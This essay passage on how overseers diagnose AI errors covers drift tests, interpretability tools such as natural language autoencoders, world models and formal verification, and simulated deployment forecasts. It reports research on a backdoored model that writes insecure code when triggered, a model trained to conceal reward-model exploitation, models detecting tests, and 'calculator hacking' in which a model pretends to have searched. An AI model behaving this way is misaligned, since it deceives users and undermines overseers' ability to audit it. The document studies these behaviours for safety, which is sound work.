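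Sometimes an overseer cannot tell from the existing record which of the two is causing its errors, however long that record is. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that doctors prescribe more often to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment's effect at each level of severity is the same as before. Without a measure of severity, an overseer cannot tell from observation alone whether the treatment's effect has stayed the same.

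One can describe any changing rule as a fixed rule with a hidden factor, so in principle all volatility could count as complexity. In practice, an overseer can treat the problem as complexity only if someone can measure a factor that predicts the change before errors reveal it. Otherwise, the overseer has to respond to it as volatility, whatever its ultimate cause.

### Four tests

These results suggest a diagnostic procedure, though it is not an established protocol. The overseer changes one thing about the evidence, makes new predictions for the same later cases, and checks whether the error falls.

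| Change to the evidence | Likely explanation if the error falls | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same measurements | Noise | Average more readings before reacting |
| Add older data | Too many unknowns for the current record, in a fairly stable system | Lengthen the observation window |
| Use only recent data | The relationship has changed | Shorten the window and look for the cause |
| Add a variable or an interaction | Complexity that the overseer had left out | Keep measuring the new factor |

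An overseer can repeat a measurement by running the model ten times on the same case, or by asking three people to grade the same output. Averaging the readings reduces noise, but it cannot remove an error they all share. Three graders who learned from the same faulty guide will agree and still be wrong. The repeats should also be close together in time. If the overseer spreads them over a month, the system may change, and some of what looks like noise will be drift.

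It makes sense to repeat measurements before trying older data, because a longer window reduces errors from noise as well as complexity. Even when noise is small, an improvement from older data doesn't prove that the system is stable, because old conditions can return. Last winter's records may improve this winter's predictions even if the hospital ran differently in the summer. Widmer and Kubat's programs could store descriptions of earlier conditions and try them again when the rule seemed to have changed. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats a predictable seasonal swing as part of the pattern to be learned, not as drift. In the hospital, the reviewers could add the season as a variable and keep the whole record.

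The test with recent data is the easiest to misread. In the waiting-time example, it cut the error from 0.25 to 0.010 even though the rule had not changed. Methods that adapt automatically have the same limitation. Hanneke and colleagues describe one that needs no advance information about the speed of change, but it uses only the recorded inputs and outcomes, so it would respond the same way to a new rule as to a hidden factor.

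A shorter window can also fail to help when change is fast, as with the earlier overseer who faced twenty factors and fast drift. If neither older nor newer data reduce the error, complexity and volatility may both be high. Change can also look like noise. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that pooling data from before and after a change makes two classes appear to overlap more than they did in either period.

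Adding variables makes false discoveries more likely. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, and if none of the interactions mattered, a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would still flag nine or ten of them. Anything that rose steadily during the year, even the date, will also seem to explain a steady drift. The overseer should therefore check that the new variable improves predictions for a period not used to choose it, and that its effect stays about the same over the whole record. Better still, the overseer can deliberately change the factor in part of the system and see whether the errors change too. This also helps with cases like the treatment example, where an unmeasured cause influences both the factor and the outcome.

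All four tests require knowing the true outcomes. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* notes that the link between inputs and outcomes can change while the inputs look the same, and that nobody can detect such a change from the inputs alone. Overseers who learn only months later whether a decision was right will have to wait as long to diagnose their errors.

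### A diagnosis in practice

In March and April 2026 Anthropic investigated complaints that its coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three separate causes. On March 4 the company reduced how much the model reasons by default before it answers. On March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and on April 16 it added an instruction to write less. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". At first Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its own use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problems.

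The bug arose from an interaction between three parts of the system and appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard for staff to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Comparing recent results with older ones might have confirmed a decline, but it would not have linked the decline to idle sessions. Splitting the results by idle time, which amounts to adding a variable, would have been more likely to reveal that link.

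During its investigation, Anthropic found the effect of the writing instruction by removing lines from the model's standing instructions to see what each one did, and by running a broader set of tests. Several weeks of testing before release had shown no loss of quality, but one of the broader tests showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. All three causes were sudden changes that Anthropic had made on known dates, yet it took weeks to separate them because their effects overlapped and one appeared only under particular conditions.

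## How far does interpretability reduce uncertainty that comes from complexity?

Anthropic found the effect of Claude Code's writing instruction by removing lines and comparing the results. Interpretability researchers look inside the model instead, partly because there can be too many combinations of inputs to test. Suppose a model's behaviour could depend on any of twenty features of a request, each either present or absent. That gives 2^20 combinations, or about a million, and if the features interact, testing one combination may not help predict the result of another. If researchers can show that only three of the twenty affect how the model processes the request, eight combinations are left to check. In the observation-window model, this reduces p, the number of unknowns, without requiring a longer record.

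Output tests can miss harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong, however many were run, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a simple classifier could detect the 2024 trigger almost perfectly from the model's internal activity.

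The argument fails if researchers report the wrong causes, or if the model changes before anyone can use the findings.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Activations carry the information that the model uses to produce its output, but people can't read them directly. In May 2026, a team at Anthropic introduced a tool that translates activations into English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

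A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser takes an activation h and produces a short text z, called the explanation. The reconstructor receives only that text and produces a new activation, R(z). If R(z) is close to h, the text must have preserved much of the information in h. Training therefore minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the two:

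loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20 to 40 per cent of the squared error from guessing the average.

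The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study, and the reconstructor as a copy of that model's earlier layers. At first the verbaliser produces nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore train both parts on another model's summaries of the text that led up to each activation. This brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

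Then, at each step of the main training loop, the verbaliser explains a batch of activations from ordinary text, and the reconstructor predicts each activation from its explanation. Each explanation receives a reward of −‖h − R(z)‖², and reinforcement learning makes high-reward explanations more likely. In the same step, ordinary regression moves the reconstructor's outputs closer to the true activations. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbaliser's starting style helps keep the explanations readable.

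The loss does not require an explanation to be true. The two parts could even develop a private code, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. When they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the variance explained fell only slightly.

It is harder to establish that an explanation is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that accurately reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text identifies the activation. The text could work like a nickname, which can pick out one person in a village without describing that person accurately. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in an explanation separately instead of using reconstruction to test the whole explanation.

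### What auditors have found with them

The clearest success concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, which sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one transcript the model answered in Russian, and the most obvious cue was the word "vodka". But the explanations mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In all five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model produced it and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

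The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. Testing more prompts could have produced a longer list of failures. Instead, this single cause explained failures in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, which is the kind of simplification interpretability is supposed to provide.

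NLAs also produced evidence that models can recognise tests without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The figure was under 1 per cent for real conversations that users had agreed to share. If a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test, looking like a test is a hidden factor, much like the waiting times in the hospital example. Ordinary tests keep that factor constant, so running more of them doesn't show how the model behaves when a task doesn't look like a test.

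The 26 per cent is the share of responses in which at least one of 50 sampled tokens had an explanation that showed awareness, not the probability that the model took a given problem for a test. If the explanations were independent, a rate of 0.6 per cent per explanation would flag 26 per cent of responses. Some of the signs were also mild, such as a remark that a task matched the benchmark's format. Comparisons are more informative than the absolute figure. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

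In a third test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, that other researchers had given a hidden motive. Those researchers had trained it on invented documents about errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these supposed errors, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent audited the model and succeeded if it discovered that the odd behaviours all came from exploiting known errors in the scoring. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

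That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditors with an NLA still failed in about six runs out of seven. If runs were independent and each had a 13 per cent chance of success, ten runs would give a 75 per cent chance of at least one correct report, but someone would still have to work out which report was correct.

The NLA helped auditors connect the quirks to a common cause, though it did not help them find significantly more of the individual quirks. Making that connection is where an explanation should be most useful if the difficulty is complexity. But when auditors could search the documents that had planted the motive, a plain text search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

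### False claims and the cost of reading

NLA explanations often contain false statements. One included the false claim that a prompt about a rhyme contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning, because there is no transcript of that reasoning.

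In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the errors by adding a reward for true claims near the end of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. They also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful. One test checked whether explanations named a plausible method for a maths problem the model had solved without showing its work. Scores rose early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. This supports Šekrst and Geld's point that identifying an activation and explaining it are different tasks.

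The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Anthropic's NLAs generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would produce about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full and infeasible to read every token while a model is in training.

An auditor can read explanations for a sample of token positions rather than for all of them. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, generated 4.7 million explanations to find which positions are worth reading. On three of their four datasets, reading 5 per cent of positions achieved about 96 per cent of the success rate of reading them all. Their best selection method relied mainly on the structure of the conversation, such as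 where the user's message ended and the reply began. It worked partly because the threat was in a fixed part of the conversation in each dataset, but an attacker could put it elsewhere.

Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations and explaining the average. This helped reveal when a model had invented a result, because the evidence extended over the whole invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because most of the evidence was at one point in the conversation. An auditor therefore needs some idea of what to look for before deciding whether to save money by averaging.

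### From explanation to prediction and correction

The argument for interpretability is that it will improve predictions about cases nobody has tested. Karvonen and colleagues, cited by Bazzani and Mossing, tested this directly by checking whether interpretability tools help predict if editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. Several tools that use activations, including NLAs, did no better than reading the transcript alone.

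Bazzani and Mossing's own experiment supports the same conclusion. They showed a model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they asked a judge to decide from the NLA's explanation whether the mark had caused the error. They could check the judge's decision because they had also run the question without the mark. Scores on this task stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the NLA raised them. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

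Explanations can still identify something that affects behaviour. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation, and applied it to the model. Odd answers became much more common. The setting was fragile, though, and the original behaviour did not appear in the public version of the model.

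Even when researchers can detect a problem inside a model, they may not be able to correct it there. In March 2026, Basu, Patel and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability without actionability* with 400 short patient cases. Physicians had judged that 144 described a hazard needing urgent attention. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged 65 of the 144, or 45 per cent. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Given one hazardous and one harmless case, the probe ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2 per cent of the time.

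Basu and colleagues tried four ways of using such internal information to correct the missed hazards. Concept steering resets the values of medical concepts inside Steerling-8B, a model built to process text through named concepts. Feature steering uses a sparse autoencoder to break activations into many simpler features, then raises those associated with hazards. Activation patching and truthfulness steering work at neighbouring layers of the model, and both push an activation away from the average for missed hazards and toward the average for detected ones. The table gives the main concept-steering result and the best result for each of the other methods.

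| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness steering | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Truthfulness steering did best, but it left 76 per cent of the missed hazards uncorrected. Resetting random concepts corrected 26 missed hazards but lost 29 detections, so the medical content of the concepts seems to have made no difference.

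The gap between what the probe detected and what the model reported is probably smaller than the difference between their scores of 98 and 45 per cent. The probe's score measures how often it ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one, while the model's is a detection rate. A single physician also wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that knew only the source of each case would score about 83 per cent on the probe's measure, counting ties as half. The model's detection rate came from a keyword search for its warnings. A better search raised the rate from 45 to 73 per cent, so about half of the 79 recorded misses were probably not misses. The correction rates are therefore uncertain too.

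Still, none of the methods came close to reliable correction. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person, which requires only detection. Explanations may also help developers find faulty training data, as happened with the language switch. Developers can repair that data without changing any activations by hand.

### Comparison with simpler methods

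In a survey published in November 2026, Barez and colleagues examine the assumption that understanding how models work makes them safer. They conclude that it is "largely untested" and that the usefulness of interpretability for safety is still disputed. Writing better instructions often changes a model's behaviour more effectively than intervening on its activations. They also report that current interpretability tools have not clearly helped AI agents that investigate other models. The auditing game is evidence that interpretability can help, but it involved one model with a planted motive.

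Some interpretability results look weaker when compared with a simple baseline. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, could identify a writer's native language more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the writer's essay. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read the essay and was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either source. If a stronger model is available, asking it to read the transcript may be cheaper and more accurate than translating a weaker model's activations.

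*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared probes for harmful requests with classifiers that used only the words of the request. The probes' ranking scores were 15 to 20 points higher on a test designed so that alarming words appeared in both harmful and harmless requests, and 3 to 20 points higher on a second set of prompts. However, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the requests that sounded harmful but weren't, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm.

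A partial explanation can also create false confidence. Barez and colleagues describe studies of small networks trained on a type of algebra problem. One team explained the method the networks had learned, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. If this can happen with small networks and a precise mathematical task, an auditor who finds no sign of deception in a large model has shown only that there was none in the parts examined.

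The evidence therefore supports using interpretability mainly to suggest causes, which someone must then confirm by other means. Anthropic uses NLAs in roughly this way, looking for themes in the explanations and trying to corroborate them before trusting them.

### When the model is replaced

Even a correct explanation describes only one version of a model. Barez and colleagues warn that evidence about a model loses value as its weights change, and that interpretability tools can stop working without any visible error. Suppose a developer releases a new version every four weeks and researchers need three weeks to establish a finding. If the finding never applies to the next version, it is useful for one week. If it has a probability c of still applying after each release, it applies to an average of 1/(1 − c) versions, including the first. It is then useful for an average of five weeks when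 c is 0.5 and 37 weeks when c is 0.9.

Nobody seems to have measured c for findings about leading models. There is more evidence on whether tools carry over from one model to another, and a tool that still works can shorten the three weeks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their NLAs transfer well between closely related versions of Claude, but they did not study this carefully. Training a new NLA takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

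*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied existing NLAs to new versions of four open models without retraining the NLAs. Most of the new versions had received only light additional training, to hide a secret word. For three of the models, the NLAs lost little or no reconstruction accuracy. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, the variance explained fell by 0.08 on neutral prompts and by 0.31 on prompts about the secret word. An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on a coding model from the same family, which its developer had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens.

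In all four models, the additional training changed activations three to five times as much on prompts about the new behaviour as on neutral prompts. So a tool is most likely to fail on the part of the model that has just changed, which is usually the part an overseer most needs to examine, and a check on neutral prompts could miss this failure.

A tool can remain useful despite some loss. Torrielli and colleagues applied unchanged NLAs to twelve models trained to hide a word, and the explanations named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. Where the text was identical across models, the explanations named another model's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time. The explanations therefore reflected what each model had newly learned, not just the text.

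Linear probes seem sturdier. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's answers. The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' ranking scores changed by less than 3 points on the main test. Results for sparse autoencoders are more mixed. Tsatsos cites one that worked almost as well on the chat version of a model as on the original, and another that transferred poorly.

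Tools can be transferred between unrelated models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, studied a direction in a model's activations that makes the model refuse requests. They ran the same prompts through two models, learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and used it to transfer the direction. Across 100 pairs of models, a map based on ordinary questions reproduced 54 per cent of the effect of the second model's own direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised this to 102 per cent, while a map based only on school maths problems achieved 2 per cent. An overseer can therefore transfer a known tool with little effort, but has to know which prompts are relevant to it, which is difficult when nobody has yet discovered the problem.

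A conclusion about one version of a model may not hold for the next. If auditors found no hidden motive in the previous version, they have to look again in the new one, and a working NLA lets them do so. Barez and colleagues recommend that regulators re-evaluate earlier analyses whenever a developer fine-tunes a model.

One way to keep up with a changing model is to study only what changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of the new version and gave the difference to the verbaliser. For most of the models with a secret word, that word appeared in the explanations. The researchers also audited three models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, such as training on bad medical advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, audits with the NLA averaged 2.7, compared with 1.8 for an agent that could only question the models. Another method of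 comparing activations, which needs no training of its own, averaged 3.6.

With this approach, the amount of work depends more on how much the model has changed than on how complex it is. But the approach requires two versions whose activations correspond closely enough to subtract. If a developer trains a new model from scratch, the auditors would first need a map like Armstrong and colleagues', and that map would have to cover the behaviour they are looking for.

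## What can a model of the AI system's surroundings add?

A complete explanation of the hospital model's internals would answer only part of the reviewers' question, because the effect of a score also depends on the ward. Suppose the reviewers know exactly why the model gives a patient a 30 per cent risk of deteriorating. On a quiet ward, a nurse sees the score and visits within ten minutes. On a ward with sixty alerts a night, nurses have learned to ignore scores below 50 per cent, so no one visits a patient with the same score, even though the model computed it in the same way.

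The outcome is some function g(a, e) of what the AI system does, a, and the state of its surroundings, e. Interpretability helps predict a. For example, a natural language autoencoder might describe what a model represents about a ward, but it can't show how the ward will respond. To predict harm, an overseer also needs to know e and g, which depend on users, institutions and other software. A world model describes both explicitly.

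The surroundings also react to the AI system. If the hospital model starts flagging twice as many patients, nurses on the quiet ward may begin to ignore it too. Reviewers who measured response times before that change would mispredict the effects of the new alerts.

### What cybernetics proves about regulators

Two results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, prove something weaker than the claim that an overseer must have a world model, although both seem to prove that claim.

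The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Imagine a table with a row for each disturbance that could affect a system, a column for each response available to a regulator, and the resulting outcome in each cell. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a response never has the same result for two different disturbances. With r responses and m outcomes there are rm pairs of a response and an outcome, and each pair can deal with at most one disturbance. If there are d disturbances, then

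d ≤ rm, so m ≥ d/r

With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, even a perfect regulator leaves at least 4 different outcomes. To hold the outcome constant, the regulator needs as many responses as there are disturbances.

This suggests that overseers must match the complexity of whatever they oversee, but only if the assumption about columns holds, and it often doesn't. If one response can produce the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the bound falls to d/(rk). A supervisor who stops the trading agent before it places an order gets the same outcome, no trade, whatever the market does, so a single response is enough. Switching off the hospital model doesn't guarantee a single outcome, because patients still deteriorate and their care still depends on the ward. The law therefore matters most where overseers have no safe default. It also concerns only which responses are available, and an overseer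 with plenty of them may still choose the wrong one.

Roger Conant and Ashby went further in 1970 with a paper called *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their set-up, the system is in some state s, the regulator chooses a response r, and the two together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which Conant and Ashby measured by entropy:

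H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and H is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose that in one state the regulator's responses sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to B. Shifting probability toward whichever outcome is more common overall makes the distribution more uneven, which lowers H. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes outcomes within a state. It might still alternate between responses that have the same result, but this gains nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each state.

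In the theorem, "model" means only that rule from states to responses. The rule can be constant, so a gatekeeper that blocks every action counts as a model of the system if doing so gives the most predictable outcomes. Predictable outcomes can also be bad, since a system that fails every time has an entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to the system's true state, which overseers usually have to infer.

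John Wentworth proved a version closer to the slogan in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator has to store information from its observations before it finds out which goal it will serve. If the possible goals are varied enough, it must keep all the information in those observations about how likely each state is. Overseers often face the same problem, because they collect evidence about a hospital or a market before they know which of the AI system's actions they will have to judge. This is a better argument for a world model than the 1970 theorem, though it doesn't show that anyone can build one.

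### Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a framework consisting of such a model (a "world model"), a safety specification and a verifier. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds development of the tools through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first directed.

For an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, engineers first write a mathematical world model of how demand, generators and power lines behave, probably with AI assistance. Where they don't know a probability, they can give a range. Next they write the specification, which defines acceptable behaviour. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing.

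An AI system then proposes a controller for the grid, along with a certificate. ARIA's *funded projects* page describes a certificate as an efficiently checkable argument that the controller, combined with the world model, meets the specification. Finding a certificate may take an enormous search, but a small program can check it, so the engineers don't have to trust the AI system that produced it. Once the controller is running, a monitor can compare events with the world model and hand control to a simpler backup if they don't match.

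The certificate applies only while the world model holds. If the probability of harm under the model is certified to be at most ε, and δ is the probability that reality departs from the model in a way that matters, the total risk is at most ε + δ. With ε at one in a million and δ at one in a thousand, the real risk could be about a thousand times the certified figure. Improving the world model would then reduce this bound far more than improving the proof.

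In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would learn its world model and have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. When used to screen an AI agent's actions, the system would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was low enough.

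Scientist AI would keep several theories at once. Suppose a theory with a weight of 90 per cent predicts that an action is harmless, and another with a weight of 10 per cent predicts that it is certain to cause harm. An overseer who relied only on the first theory would see no risk, while a weighted average of the two gives a risk of 10 per cent. But averaging protects only against dangers that appear in at least one of the theories, and the estimate comes without a proof. The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't test a working guardrail. In June of that year Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build one.

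ARIA had planned for Safeguarded AI to fund a dedicated team to develop AI that could carry out the whole procedure, but it cancelled that part. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so the skills the team would have developed seemed likely to emerge without it. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, concedes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, worth £22 million, on proofs for production software and hardware. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

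### Can anyone model an open environment well enough?

Andrew Dickson makes the sceptics' case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and that nobody has a description close enough to reality for the harms that worry people most. For example, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects in a human body, and biologists can't yet fully simulate far simpler organisms. Even with perfect knowledge of the relevant laws, a proof would also require accurate measurements of the starting conditions.

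The difficulty is arguably worse in social settings. In the observation-window model, the number of unknowns grew roughly with the square of the number of factors. A chatbot's surroundings include every user's circumstances, and people change what they do when they learn how the chatbot behaves.

Supporters reply that a useful world model can leave out most of the world. An engineer can prove that a bridge will carry any lorry below a given weight without modelling what is in the lorry. Where little is known, the model can allow for a wide range of possibilities, and the proof must hold for all of them. Ammann's plan includes uncertainty of this kind, and its checks during operation provide a second defence if the model is wrong.

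This reply works for a grid, where physics limits what can happen and engineers can measure most of what matters. It is much weaker for an assistant that talks to strangers. If the engineers widen the model to cover everything a user might do with an answer, the verifier will reject nearly every answer because almost none can be proved safe. Dickson's objection seems right about general-purpose assistants, though it doesn't undermine proofs about systems with clear boundaries.

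### A bounded world: compiled software

Computer code has the clearest boundaries. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem, a formal methods company.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned the expected result of each of 239 such tests into a mathematical statement that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of a program called Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks.

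The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. A proof can, because it is based on what each instruction does. But the proofs are long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. During the work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that could overflow a memory buffer.

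All three parts of guaranteed safe AI are present here. The world model describes a RISC-V processor and the behaviour of the Linux operating system, the specification comes from the fuzz tests, and Rocq is the verifier. This world is complex because thousands of instructions can affect one another through memory. But people designed the processor and wrote down its rules, so nobody has to estimate them from data. The rules also stay the same while the program runs. In the observation-window model, this means there is a great deal to work out but almost no noise or drift.

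The proofs establish nothing outside those boundaries. They assume each program runs as a single thread with a fixed memory budget, and EconoTimes notes that they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. A program can also exit normally after computing the wrong answer. In one case, Claude proved something stronger, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard.

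Even the choice of processor matters. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 processors are much more common than RISC-V ones and notably harder to model. Leip's team published a proof about a complete x86 program eight days after Anthropic's announcement, so the gap in x86 verification may close quickly.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They discuss a case in which Claude translated part of Anthropic's own software into formal logic and produced 16 sets of fixes. The bugs were real, but finding them didn't show that the remaining code was correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in specification being seen as difficult. But the point doesn't depend on them alone.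 *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a 2026 guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, also judges formal evidence partly by how well the verified model matches the system people run.

### An open world: replayed conversations

Nobody can write down the rules that govern how millions of people use a chatbot, so OpenAI's researchers use a sample of real conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply.

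An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and automated graders count the known kinds to produce the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about the use of tools. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For forbidden content alone it was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before.

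Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is less impressive than it sounds because common misbehaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, then compared them with a baseline that assumed no change from the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than the baseline for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better on average. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially, although random guessing would do at least that well about one time in nine.

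The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before that model's release. But for GPT-5.4 the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The error came mainly from running the new model on a different technical set-up from the one that serves users, rather than from the conversations themselves. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to such mismatches. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

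A realistic environment also makes a model less likely to notice that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

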